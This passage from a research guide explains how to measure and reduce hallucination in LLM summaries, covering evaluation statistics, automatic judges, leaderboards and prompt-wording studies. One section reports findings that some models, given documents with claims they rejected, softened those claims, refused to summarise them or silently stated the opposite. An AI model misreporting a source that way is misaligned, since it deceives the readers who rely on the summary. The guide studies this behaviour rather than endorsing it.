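4. **Count omissions separately.** Before reading the summary, list the facts that it should contain. Then mark the ones that are missing.
5. **Compute precision and recall.** Precision is the number of supported claims divided by all the claims in the summary. Recall is the number of listed facts that the summary contains divided by all the listed facts.

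The separate label for inferences lets a team calculate the rate under a strict rule and a lenient one without labeling everything again. The clinical scribes who worked with BN and colleagues also had one, alongside "hallucination" and "misunderstanding". (The section on reporting what a user wanted describes a manual review of summaries from Clio, Anthropic's system for analysing conversations.)

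A small trial run is worth the time. Bao and colleagues tried out their labels on 30 summaries and found that the annotators didn't know the European sports terms in many of them, and that some source passages contradicted themselves.

The list of facts in step 4 matters because "complete" has no fixed meaning. Ramnath and colleagues found that 73.4% of the summaries left out at least one detail of the conversation, while 29.7% failed to mention at least one whole turn. Neither figure measures how many summaries lacked something their readers needed, since different readers need different things.

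### A small example

Suppose the assistant answers the gym question from the first section by telling the user to email their name and membership number, and adds that many gyms require 30 days' notice. The conversation ends there. A summariser then writes: "The user asked how to cancel a gym membership by email because they moved last month. The assistant told them to send their name and membership number, and the user agreed."

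| Claim | Label |
|---|---|
| The user asked how to cancel a gym membership by email | Supported |
| The user moved last month | Supported |
| The move is the reason for the request | Inferred |
| The assistant told the user to send their name and membership number | Supported |
| The user agreed | Unsupported |

Three of the five claims are supported, so precision is 60%. Under a rule that accepts the inference, it is 80%.

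The checker had listed four facts: the request, the move, the details to send and the notice period. The summary leaves out the notice period, so recall is three out of four, or 75%. The omission does not affect precision, but it could cost the user another month's fee.

The rate for a whole sample is the total number of invented claims divided by the total number of claims across all the summaries. Averaging the summaries' separate percentages would give a summary with two claims as much weight as one with twenty.

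### How much a sample can tell

Suppose 8 of 200 summaries, or 4%, contain at least one invented claim. Another 200 summaries from the same system might include 5 or 12. A 95% confidence interval shows how far chance alone could have shifted this rate. If someone drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

For low rates, a good choice is Wilson's formula, where *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of summaries and *z* is 1.96:

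(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With 8 faulty summaries in 200, the interval runs from about 2% to 8%. Even if the sample had no faulty summaries, the upper limit would be about 1.9%. Halving the width of an interval takes roughly four times as many summaries. For example, 32 faulty summaries in 800 would give an interval of about 3% to 6%.

Small samples are therefore unreliable for ranking prompts. If a second prompt produced 14 faulty summaries in 200, its rate would be 7%, with an interval of about 4% to 11%. The first prompt may be better, but a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. The interval also accounts only for random sampling error, not for labeling mistakes or a sample that leaves out the difficult sources.

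### Rates per claim and per summary

A summary counts as faulty if any of its claims is unsupported, so longer summaries fail more often even if the error rate per claim stays the same. If each claim has a probability *p* of being unsupported, and errors are independent, a summary with *k* claims has at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If 2% of claims were invented, independently of one another, about 18% of ten-claim summaries and about 33% of twenty-claim summaries would contain at least one invented claim. Real errors tend to cluster, which makes the rate per summary lower.

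Error rates per summary and per sentence are easy to confuse. Ramprasad and colleagues found inconsistencies in about 23% of GPT-4's summaries, while Ding and colleagues found that about 6% of GPT-5's sentences were plainly unfaithful. If errors were independent, a 6% rate per sentence would mean that about 22% of four-sentence summaries contained an unfaithful sentence, which is close to the GPT-4 figure. The studies also used different sources and rules, so their results are not directly comparable.

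Clustering also affects the interval. Two thousand claims from 200 summaries provide less information than 2,000 claims each from a different summary, so using *n* = 2,000 in Wilson's formula would make the interval too narrow.

### Automatic judges

Hand-checking is slow, so most published rates come from software, of which there are two main kinds. One is an entailment model, usually a small model trained to decide whether one text follows from another. It scores how well the source supports a claim or a whole summary, and anything that scores above a set cut-off counts as supported. Some versions compare each summary sentence with each source sentence and combine the scores.

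A judge model is a general-purpose language model that receives the source, the summary and written instructions. It writes its verdict as text, sometimes after explaining its reasons. Its rules are easy to change, because they are in the prompt. (Judge models can also help correct summaries, which a later section covers.)

Researchers usually score detectors by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty summaries the detector catches and the share of sound ones it passes. Plain accuracy would be misleading when faulty summaries are rare. If 4% of summaries are faulty, a program that passes everything is right 96% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 50%.

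*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared both kinds of detector on four collections of human-labeled summaries. GPT-4o had the best average, 77.4%, when it judged whole summaries. It averaged 73.0% when it checked them claim by claim, possibly because a summary fails if any of its claims does, so each extra verdict is another chance of a false alarm. Bespoke-MiniCheck, a small detector with 7 billion parameters, reached 73.5% on whole summaries, so a large general-purpose model isn't always necessary.

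### FaithBench and FaithJudge

FaithBench, a benchmark by Bao and colleagues, tests detectors on difficult cases. The team took summaries from the public leaderboard of Vectara, the software company where many of them work. Each passage had summaries from ten different models, and the team kept passages where five popular detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries. After they removed unsuitable passages, 75 remained, with 750 summaries.

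Eleven annotators marked every suspect phrase and explained their decisions. They labeled each phrase "unwanted", "questionable" or "benign" (an addition that a reader would accept). Each summary received the worst label given to any of its phrases.

The best detector, RAGAS, reached a balanced accuracy of 62.31%. It splits a summary into claims and here used GPT-4o to check them. GPT-4o scored between 52% and 56% when it checked whole summaries, and Vectara's own detector, HHEM-2.1, scored 55%. For nine of the 13 detectors whose errors the team analysed, more than 70% of the errors were unwanted hallucinations that the detector had labelled consistent.

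These scores are low partly because the team chose cases on which detectors disagreed and then tested some of the same detectors on them. The scores therefore measure how well detectors handle hard cases rather than typical summaries.

The choice of rule also changed the ranking of the summarisers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for third best, with a rate of 48%, when only unwanted content counted. When questionable and benign content counted too, its rate was 83% and it fell to seventh.

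FaithJudge, the method that Tamber and colleagues propose, shows a judge model other summaries of the same article, with hallucinations marked and labeled by annotators, before it assesses a new one. On FaithBench, the judge received nine labeled summaries for each new one. OpenAI's o3-mini reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0% with these examples, compared with 68.8% using the best ordinary prompt without them. Both figures leave out the benign and questionable cases, so they aren't comparable with the 62% above.

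The examples mainly helped the judge catch more of the faulty summaries. FaithJudge still often missed benign additions, passing 50 of 84 summaries with that label as consistent. It also needs labeled summaries of the same article it is judging, so it can't be used on a new conversation that has none. It suits a fixed test set, because a team could label several summaries of each source once and reuse them whenever it changes the model or the prompt.

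Even a judge this good can report a badly wrong rate. FaithJudge caught 322 of 396 unwanted cases (81%) and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 consistent ones (13%). If a judge with these error rates checked 1,000 summaries, 40 of them faulty, it would flag about 33 of the faulty summaries and about 128 of the sound ones. It would report a rate of 16% instead of 4%, and four out of five flagged summaries would be fine. The judge would probably raise fewer false alarms on ordinary summaries, but when faults are rare, even a few false alarms can outnumber the correct flags.

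A team that knows the judge's error rates can correct for them, as epidemiologists do with imperfect medical tests:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this gives (0.160 − 0.133) ÷ (0.813 − 0.133), or 4%. The error rates have to be accurate and come from hand-labeled summaries of the same kind. If the team believed the false-alarm rate was 15% instead of 13.3%, the formula would give about 1.5%.

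### Vectara's leaderboard

The best-known public comparison of summarisers is the leaderboard Vectara has run since 2023. Every model summarises the same articles, with instructions to use only the passage and not to infer. HHEM scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Vectara publishes the share of each model's summaries that count as hallucinations. Refusals don't count as hallucinations, but Vectara also publishes the share of articles each model summarised.

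The original set had about 1,000 articles, with a median length of roughly 217 words. Over time the leading models' scores became too close for the ranking to separate them well. In late 2025 Vectara replaced the set with more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, on subjects including law, medicine and finance. About half are complex texts, such as a passage from a microchip manual.

The rates rose sharply. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, then newly released, had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. The articles and the prompt had both changed, so the increase doesn't mean models had become worse. These models are now a year old, and their scores are a poor guide to their successors.

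Vectara sells HHEM and a tool that corrects hallucinations, and it recommends both at the end of its announcement. High hallucination rates are good for its business. But its staff also helped write the FaithBench and FaithJudge papers, which openly report HHEM's weaknesses.

### Why did reasoning models score worse?

The models above 10% are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Vectara had noticed the pattern in early 2025, on the old articles. Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?* compares four pairs of related models:

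| Without reasoning | Rate | With reasoning | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.9% | DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3.0% | QwQ-32B-Preview | 16.1% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | o1 | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.3% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1.8% |

A test by Vectara counts against the explanation that the reasoning itself introduces errors, at least for R1 and V3. Vectara put R1's written reasoning into V3's prompt and had V3 write the summary. V3's rate fell slightly, from 3.9% to 3.3%. On about 1,000 articles that drop could be chance, but R1's reasoning clearly didn't raise V3's rate to anything near 14%. When Vectara instead told V3 to think step by step, the rate fell to 1.5%.

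A second explanation is that R1 adds helpful background, which Vectara calls "overhelping". R1 summarised an article about plants found in an "elaborate grow house" as being about cannabis, and one that gave case numbers for an unnamed disease as being about COVID-19. To test this explanation, five annotators reviewed 50 pairs of summaries in which HHEM had passed one model's summary and failed the other's. They found hallucinations in 46 of R1's summaries and 19 of V3's. The hallucinations were benign in 33 of R1's summaries and 7 of V3's, which leaves 13 and 12 summaries with hallucinations that were not benign. In this sample, nearly all of the difference between the models came from additions that were true or sensible.

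HHEM's verdicts determined which pairs the annotators saw, so the sample isn't typical, and Vectara accepts that it may overstate the share of benign additions. The review also describes what R1 adds without explaining why. In Semafor's *DeepSeek hallucinates more than other AI models*, Vectara's Ofer Mendelevitch blames training that improved reasoning at the expense of other abilities. This explanation would fit the much smaller gaps for OpenAI's and Google's models in the table, but nobody outside DeepSeek could test it directly.

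The choice of detector also explains part of the gap. Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* also reports results from pairs of judge models. In these results, R1's hallucination rate was between 3.1% and 4.4%, and V3's was between 2.0% and 3.0%. R1 was still worse, but by about one percentage point instead of ten. For OpenAI's models the order reversed, with o1 slightly better than GPT-4o.

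The 50 pairs suggest why. The annotators counted benign additions as hallucinations, and on R1's summaries HHEM agreed with them 88% of the time. A judge model with a plain prompt agreed only 14% of the time, because it didn't flag most of the benign additions. Telling it to check each sentence raised its agreement to 78%, but made it slightly worse on V3's summaries.

The evidence suggests that R1 tends to add background knowledge, which strict detectors flag but lenient ones don't. The late-2025 results are harder to interpret because they don't separate benign additions from false ones or compare each reasoning model with a matching non-reasoning version. A model's strength at difficult problems is no evidence that it will keep to the source when it summarises.

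### Detectors on medical summaries

Ramprasad and colleagues had found that detectors performed poorly on circumstantial inference in everyday chats. BN and colleagues at Amazon tested detectors on summaries of doctor-patient conversations, using two sets of errors.

For the first set, the team kept existing notes and had a language model rewrite the conversations so that they no longer mentioned certain facts. In one case, the model replaced all the references to knee pain, while the note still said "knee pain". The team therefore knew how many unsupported facts each note contained. Medical scribes checked the 570 rewritten conversations and corrected 428 lines. The second set contained natural errors, which scribes found in summaries by four language models.

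The researchers measured the correlation between each detector's score and the number of errors, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship. The best existing detector, FENICE, reached 0.45 on the planted errors but only 0.10 on the natural ones. No existing detector exceeded 0.16 on natural errors.

The team's own methods list the facts in the conversation and in the summary, then look for facts in the summary's list that have no match in the conversation's. The best method scored about 0.37 on natural errors. Surprisingly, checking the summary's facts against the full conversation worked less well than checking them against the extracted list.

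A correlation of 0.37 is an improvement but still weak. The comparison also somewhat favours the new methods, because they count errors, whereas many older detectors give the whole summary one score. The natural errors also included inferences, which some detectors may reasonably accept. Even so, FENICE's drop from 0.45 to 0.10 is a good reason to test detectors on mistakes a summariser has made, not only on planted ones.

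### How a measurement can mislead

A judge that accepts plausible inferences will report a low invention rate for a summariser that makes many of them. The judge might accept "because they moved" in the gym summary, and the team would not learn that the summariser invents reasons. More detailed instructions help only a little. When Ramnath and colleagues gave judges a list of specific errors instead of a short definition of hallucination, Claude Sonnet 4.5's balanced accuracy rose from 65% to 68%, and GPT-5's from 66% to 67%. Both did little better than guessing on subtle changes of meaning. A team can find out how lenient its judge is by testing it on summaries whose inferences people have already labelled.

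Easy sources also lower the measured rate. GPT-4o's 1.5% on the old leaderboard came from mostly short articles. In FaithBench, which took its hard cases from the same collection, annotators found unwanted content in 40% of GPT-4o's summaries. Neither figure predicts how GPT-4o would do on a company's support chats. Vectara found higher rates on longer and more complex articles. The effect of length may be partly due to Vectara's prompt, which limits a summary to 20% of the article's length. A longer article can therefore have a longer summary, with more claims that could be unsupported.

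Finally, a score for faithfulness alone rewards a model for saying little. The summary "The user asked about a gym membership" has perfect precision but contains none of the four facts on the checker's list. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that a model could avoid all hallucinations by copying out the article. Refusing to summarise the hardest articles would also lower a model's rate on Vectara's leaderboard, so the share of articles it answered matters. Because the summariser that invents less may be leaving more out, a team comparing two summarisers should also look at recall, average length and refusals.

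## Writing the prompt

The prompt is the easiest part of a summariser to change, and most advice about it sounds obvious, such as asking for accuracy, naming the reader or telling the model not to guess. Few researchers have tested these instructions individually. Two who tested a plain request for accuracy found that most of the models did worse with it than without it.

### A loose prompt and a tight one

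Suppose that a support team uses this prompt on the gym conversation from the previous section:

> Summarise this conversation. Explain why the customer is leaving, how they feel about the gym and how the issue was resolved. Be accurate.

There, the user mentioned a move, and the assistant said which details to email and that many gyms require 30 days' notice. A model might reply:

> The customer is leaving because they moved, and is unhappy with the gym. The assistant explained that gyms require 30 days' notice. The customer agreed to email their details, which resolved the issue.

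A tighter prompt could read:

> Write a summary for a support agent who will answer this user's next message. Use these four headings.
> Request: what the user asked for.
> Background: facts the user gave about their situation, introduced with "the user said".
> Answer: what the assistant told the user. Keep limiting words such as "many" and "usually".
> User's response: what the user wrote after the answer.
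> If the conversation contains nothing for a heading, write "not stated". Do not give a cause, motive or feeling unless the user stated it, and then quote the user's words. Stop after the last section.

Each change targets a particular claim in the faulty summary:

| Change to the prompt | Invented claim it targets |
|---|---|
| Asks what the user requested instead of why they are leaving | The move is the reason for leaving |
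| Drops the question about feelings and bans unquoted ones | The user is unhappy with the gym |
| Tells the model to keep words such as "many" | Gyms in general require 30 days' notice |
| Allows "not stated" under "User's response" | The user agreed to send the details |
| Drops the question about the outcome and forbids a closing comment | The issue was resolved |

Dropping the three questions probably matters most, because each one presupposes an answer that the conversation doesn't contain. A narrow question helps only if the source can answer it. Error rates rose when Belem and colleagues narrowed the task to information that several documents shared.

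Naming the reader and purpose helps the model decide what to leave out. A support agent needs the notice period, but a team studying cancellations might not. *Less Back-and-Forth* (2026), which compares prompting styles, pairs the bare prompt "Summarise this" with one that names a reader (a computer science student who isn't an expert), a focus and a length. None of those additions is an instruction to keep to the text. The requested focus includes "why it matters", which could even lead the model to add a claim that the text doesn't make.

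If the prompt allows "not stated" as an answer, the model can write that under a heading instead of guessing. Models don't always do so, as the experiment with "No insights found" showed. A team that wants the guesses can ask for them in a separate field. The section on reporting what a user wanted covers this approach, along with the prompt for Clio.

The rule about quoting has the model search for where the user stated a reason instead of judging what the reason was. A model could still quote "I moved last month" as the reason for cancelling, but the reader would then see how weak the evidence was.

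Sample summaries can show the model what a good answer looks like. At least one sample should have "not stated" under a heading, or the samples will suggest that every heading should be filled.

### What happened when researchers asked for accuracy

The loose prompt ends with "Be accurate". In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) tested a similar request on summaries of scientific papers, looking for conclusions broader than those in the papers.

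The researchers used ten models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, LLaMA 2 70B, LLaMA 3.3 70B, Claude 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek. The models produced 4,900 summaries, 4,300 from 200 abstracts and 600 from 100 full articles. Half the abstracts came from medical journals such as *The Lancet*, and half from general science journals such as *Nature*. All the full articles reported clinical studies.

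Two experts coded the conclusions of each text as "generalised" if a statement of results did any of the following:

- **It was a generic.** "Parental warmth is protective" describes a whole category, with no "many" or "75%" to limit it.
- **It was in the present tense.** "The drug lowers blood pressure" reaches further than "the drug lowered blood pressure", which describes the people in the study.
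- **It recommended an action.** "Doctors should offer the therapy" goes further than "patients benefited from the therapy".

A third researcher, who didn't know where the texts came from, coded 100 of them separately. Agreement was high, ranging from 0.79 to 0.95.

A conclusion broader than the source's is a form of invention, even if every word in it comes from the source. In one of the study's examples, a trial found that two doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. That claim would be false with "according to the source" in front of it, because the trial's conclusion covers only two doses and 26 weeks and does not mention safety. Dropping a limit differs from an ordinary omission because it makes the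 remaining claim broader than the source's. Changing "many gyms" to "gyms" in the gym summary has the same effect.

Overall, the odds of a generalised conclusion were twice as high in the models' summaries as in the abstracts. Summaries from six of the ten models differed significantly from the originals. The exceptions were GPT-3.5 Turbo and the three Claude models.

The paper's largest figures need careful reading because they are ratios of odds. The odds are the share of texts with a generalised conclusion divided by the share without one. The paper describes LLaMA 3.3 as 39 times more likely than the abstracts to generalise. But in the raw counts for medical papers, 20 of 100 abstracts had a generalised conclusion and 89 of LLaMA 3.3's summaries did, about four and a half times as many.

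For the full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had expert summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. These didn't differ significantly from the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries. This is a demanding comparison, because the experts were specialists writing for specialists, while the models weren't given a role or told who the reader was. The gap might have been smaller if the prompt had named a reader, or if press officers had written the human summaries.

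### Why the request may have backfired

The researchers compared three prompts. The first was a simple request for a summary. The second, a "systematic" prompt, included the instruction "take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step". The third, an accuracy prompt, included the instruction "do not introduce any inaccuracies when summarizing".

The table gives the results for 100 medical abstracts. Each figure is the number of summaries with a generalised conclusion, minus the 20 abstracts that already had one.

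| Model | Simple | Systematic | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 17 | 26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 30 | 36 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |

Five of the six models did worst with the accuracy prompt, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with it. Across all models, the accuracy prompt raised the odds of a generalised conclusion by a factor of 1.9. The systematic prompt made no significant difference.

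Two statements in the paper don't match its counts. The abstract says that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases "even when explicitly prompted for accuracy", but 26% is DeepSeek's figure for the simple prompt. With the accuracy prompt, the range was 60–73%. The discussion says the accuracy prompt increased overgeneralisation by up to 15%, which is right for ChatGPT-4o, but DeepSeek's figure rose by 41 percentage points.

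The average effect could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the factor of 1.9 runs from 1.11 to 3.26, and the result only just passed the study's threshold for significance. But chance can hardly explain DeepSeek's jump from 26 to 67.

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies in a prompt might make them more likely, much as trying not to think of a pink elephant brings one to mind. Psychologists call this effect in people "ironic rebound". The researchers present this explanation as untested, and it doesn't account for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's improvement.

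They also suggest that human raters reward confident, widely applicable answers during training. *Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests that models treat generic statements as more credible than they should. Either idea could explain why models overgeneralise, but not why asking for accuracy made it worse.

A simpler possibility is that "inaccuracies" is the wrong word, because it can mean either false statements about the world or misreports of the source. A model that interprets the request in the first sense may write what it treats as established fact, in the present tense, instead of what one study found. This explanation is also untested, but it is consistent with a detail in the counts.

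The paper breaks the changes down by type for the four older models. In every condition, as many summaries introduced a generalised conclusion as moved from past to present tense, so the main score largely measures tense, at least for these models. With the accuracy prompt, tense shifts rose from 23 to 33 per 200 abstracts for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 41 to 47 for GPT-4 Turbo. New recommendations also rose, from 3 to 7 and from 5 to 10 respectively. But new generics stayed at 31 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and fell from 51 to 47 for GPT-4 Turbo.

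So the request did not make every kind of overgeneralisation more common in those two models. Changing "was associated with" to "is associated with" is also a milder fault than using a 26-week trial to make a general claim about safety. For the newer models, where the request backfired most, the paper gives only totals.

The study's temperature result was clearer. At temperature 0, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. If half of the summaries at 0.7 had such a conclusion, about 19% would have one at 0. Peters and Chin-Yee collected 400 summaries at temperature 0 and recommend that setting for important work. The section on temperature covers how far this result applies to other kinds of invention.

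A prompt for summarizing a scientific paper could ask the model to keep the past tense and specific details, namely who took part, the dose and the duration, instead of asking generally for accuracy. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend that developers build in a requirement to use the past tense, but they did not test such a prompt.

### Revising a prompt for clinical notes

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues at Tortus AI, a company that makes software for clinical notes, revised their prompts over 18 experiments. They published the study as *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025).

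In most experiments, GPT-4 wrote notes from the same 25 transcripts of mock consultations with family doctors. The temperature was always 0. Two doctors compared each sentence of a note with the transcript and marked it as a hallucination if the transcript didn't support it. They also marked relevant transcript sentences that the note had left out. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error was "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

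Of 12,999 note sentences, 191 (1.47%) contained invented content, and 84 of those errors were major. Of 49,590 transcript sentences, the notes wrongly omitted 1,712 (3.45%), with 286 major omissions. Each note averaged about 0.4 sentences with invented content and 3.8 omissions, which are easier to compare than the percentages because those have different bases. Invented causes made up only 10% of the invented content, while outright fabrications made up 43% and statements that reversed a fact made up 30%.

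The 1.47% error rate combines results from good and bad prompts, and from one experiment in which clinicians wrote the notes themselves, so it is not the rate for any one prompt. The clinicians' notes had slightly more invented content than the model's but fewer omissions.

The GPT-4 prompt in Experiment 3 had many of the usual safeguards. It described every decision as "life or death", banned anything not in the transcript, required "[NOT MENTIONED]" where information was missing and prohibited linking causes to conditions unless the physician had done so. The prompt in Experiment 8 kept "[NOT MENTIONED]" and the ban on outside content but dropped the "life or death" line and the separate rule about causes. It also used a different template, allowed the status "unknown" for a medical problem and added detailed style rules, such as keeping quantities and noting which symptoms the patient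 didn't have.

| Errors in 25 notes | Experiment 3 | Experiment 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Major hallucinations | 4 | 1 |
| Major omissions | 24 | 10 |
| Minor omissions | 114 | 74 |

Omissions fell substantially. The number of sentences with major hallucinations fell by only three, which could easily be chance. Because so much changed at once, it's unclear which instruction helped. The result suggests that dramatic warnings aren't necessary. It doesn't support the rule against causes, since the prompt without that rule did at least as well.

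In another series, GPT-4 filled in a fixed set of fields. Between experiments 6 and 11, the team added style rules and restricted the headings. Major omissions fell from 61 to 0 and minor ones from 130 to 54, but hallucinations fell only from 4 to 3. Better prompts in this study mostly made the notes more complete, partly because invented content was already rare.

Asgari and colleagues also tuned and scored the prompts on the same 25 consultations, so the best prompts may suit those consultations better than new ones. Anyone adopting their wording should test it on new sources.

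### Selecting first, then writing

Another common recommendation is to have the model collect the relevant passages before it writes. If it can't find a passage that gives a motive, for example, it should leave motives out of the summary. A reviewer can also check a short list of passages faster than a whole transcript.

Experiment 5 by Asgari and colleagues tried a version of this. GPT-4 first broke the transcript into short facts and then wrote the note from them. The results were much worse than with the prompt from experiment 3:

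| Errors in 25 notes | Written from the transcript | Written from extracted facts |
|---|---|---|
| Major hallucinations | 4 | 25 |
| Minor hallucinations | 5 | 29 |
| Major omissions | 24 | 47 |
| Minor omissions | 114 | 188 |

The method produced six times as many hallucinations in the same 25 consultations, a difference too large to put down to chance, and the team judged it too unreliable to take further. The paper doesn't establish the cause, but a likely one is that short facts lose their context. In a consultation, "chest pain" could be a symptom, a doctor's question or something the patient denied. If the list doesn't record which, the model has to guess when it writes the note.

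Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, told five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list the three to five most important claims in a source, find evidence for each and then write the summary from the list. Human judges compared the results with summaries written by people. On faithfulness, the judges preferred the human summaries in 68% of comparisons under the standard prompt and 65% under the list-first prompt. With only 120 source texts, that difference could be chance. The models also did better on informativeness and worse on conciseness under the list-first prompt.

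The tests differ in several ways that might matter. Liu and colleagues used much newer models and mostly written documents, and they asked for evidence as well as claims. Their models also listed the claims and wrote the summary in one answer, with the source still in the prompt.

Neither test required the model to copy passages word for word, which would preserve more context than a list of facts. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation* (2025) comes closer by repeating sentences from the abstract in some of its seven prompts. But this pilot study measured invention only indirectly, by how closely the summary matched a reference text in wording and meaning.

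Anyone who tries the method should keep the full source in the prompt and have the model copy whole passages with the speaker's name. Ordinary software can then confirm that each passage appears in the source, but it can't confirm that the passage supports the claim.

Asking a model to select evidence is also different from giving it a general instruction to reason step by step. The step-by-step instruction made no significant difference in Peters and Chin-Yee's tests, but DeepSeek-V3's hallucination rate on Vectara's leaderboard fell when Vectara added it. The instruction's effect seems to depend on the model and the source.

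### Naming the errors in the prompt

Warning a model about particular errors goes back at least to *Don't Believe Everything You Read* (Vakharia, Joshi and colleagues, 2023), in which GPT-4 and LLaMA 2 summarised chats from SAMSum. One prompt listed types of hallucination, such as naming the wrong person or giving the wrong time or place. The model had to label every word of its own summary as sound or as one of these errors, following a worked example.

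The ROUGE-1 score, a measure of word overlap, rose from 0.40 to 0.47. Asking the model to explain its labels as well didn't raise it further. A sample summary by itself barely changed the score, which was 0.39 without one and 0.40 with one. The researchers concluded that thinking about hallucinations improves summaries. But ROUGE is a poor measure of faithfulness, and they didn't count the errors in the new summaries, so this early example of the approach doesn't show that it reduces invented content.

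Indukuri and Agrawal (2026), in *Grounded Optimization*, counted errors in résumés rewritten to suit a job advert, rather than in summaries. With no safeguards, GPT-4.1-nano added an average of 2.48 detectable errors per résumé, mostly cloud-computing services that the person had never listed. When they added specific rules to the prompt, such as not to invent a company, change a degree or reduce the number of bullet points, the detected errors fell to zero in all 25 résumés.

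This is the most striking result for specific prohibitions, but it covers one small model at temperature 0. The detectors looked for only a few kinds of error, and the model may have avoided these partly by changing less of the text. Indukuri and Agrawal warn that the result doesn't generalise. Their tests of other models and temperatures used the prompt rules only in combination with other safeguards, so how well the rules work alone in those settings is unknown.

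### Telling the model to use only the source

The most common instruction is probably to report only what the document states. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested it on 15 models in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, using documents written to be hard to report faithfully. Each document presented a claim that models tend to reject, such as medical misinformation, as the finding of a large study. Without the instruction, models sometimes softened the claim, refused to summarise it or stated the opposite without saying so.

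The instruction raised the models' overall faithfulness scores by a median of 8.8 percentage points. GPT-4o gained 17.5 points and Llama-3.1-70B gained 17.2. But five of the 15 models did worse, with Gemma-3 12B losing 6.6 points.

On sensitive topics, Gemma had often reported the claim correctly and then added a separate disclaimer. The new prompt forbade adding any "knowledge, opinion, or judgment", which ruled out the disclaimer, and Gemma's faithfulness on those topics fell by 26.3 points as a result. It might have been better to give the disclaimer its own place, as with guesses about a user's motives.

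The results show that the instruction can help one model and harm another, but not how well it would prevent additions such as "because they moved". Most summarisers rarely process documents like these, and the errors mostly changed what the source said rather than adding to it.

Liu and colleagues tested more ordinary material. They compared a one-sentence request for a summary with a detailed prompt that gave guidance on the subject, standards of quality and a format. For four of their five collections, the detailed prompt also told the model not to use information from outside the source. Human summaries were judged more faithful than the model summaries in 74% of comparisons when the prompt was short and 68% when it was detailed. This suggests that detail helps current models a little, but it doesn't show which details matter, and 120 texts is a small sample for measuring a six-point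 difference.

### Tested instructions and customary ones

| Instruction | Evidence on faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Avoid inaccuracies | Tested separately: worse for five of six models, better for one |
| Report only what the document states | Tested separately on claims that models reject: usually better, but worse for five of 15 models |
| List facts or claims first | Tested twice: much worse with GPT-4, perhaps slightly better with 2026 models |
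| Copy exact passages first | Customary |
| Write "not stated" if information is missing | Models often ignored a similar option; in clinical notes, tested only along with other changes |
| Give no causes or motives unless quoted | Customary; a related ban appeared in a clinical prompt, but nobody isolated its effect |
| Answer one narrow question | Customary; a narrower task raised error rates in one study |
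| Write for a named reader | Customary |
| Follow a sample summary | Customary; one test found almost no change in word overlap |

"Customary" here means that none of these studies measured the instruction's separate effect on faithfulness. The tight gym prompt relies mostly on customary instructions. They are still reasonable because they are easy to add and each one targets a known error, but a team should treat them as guesses about how its own model will behave. It can test them by removing one line at a time, starting with the general request for accuracy, and running each version on the same sources. Later sections cover two other common additions, word limits and instructions to check the draft.

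## Reporting what a user wanted

The tight gym prompt calls for what the user requested, without motives the user didn't state. Many readers of summaries want more than that. A gym would like to know why its members leave, and a phone assistant can offer better help if it has information about what the phone's owner is trying to do. But "what the user wanted" can mean three things, and a record usually contains only one of them.

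The request is what the user asked for, which in the gym message is how to cancel a membership by email. The goal is the outcome the request seems to serve, here ending the membership. The motive is the reason for wanting that outcome, and the gym user didn't give one.

Grice's test of what a speaker could add without contradiction separates the request, the goal and the motive. The user can't deny the request, but they could add "I haven't decided whether to leave yet", so even the goal is an inference, though a fairly safe one. They could add almost anything about the motive. A member who is short of money and a member who has found a better gym could both have moved last month and typed the same two sentences, so a reader can't tell the motive from the message.

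If the user states a reason, the summary can report it as the user's statement, but it may not be the whole reason. For example, if a gym lets members end their contracts early when they move away, members have an incentive to mention a move.

### Guessing a goal from someone's actions

Berkovitch, Caduri and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying User Goals From UI Trajectories*, tested how well people can work out a user's goal without being told it. They used recordings of people carrying out written tasks on websites and Android phones. Two language-technology specialists saw the screens and actions but not the task, and wrote down the most likely goal. Each specialist described 50 web sessions and 50 phone sessions.

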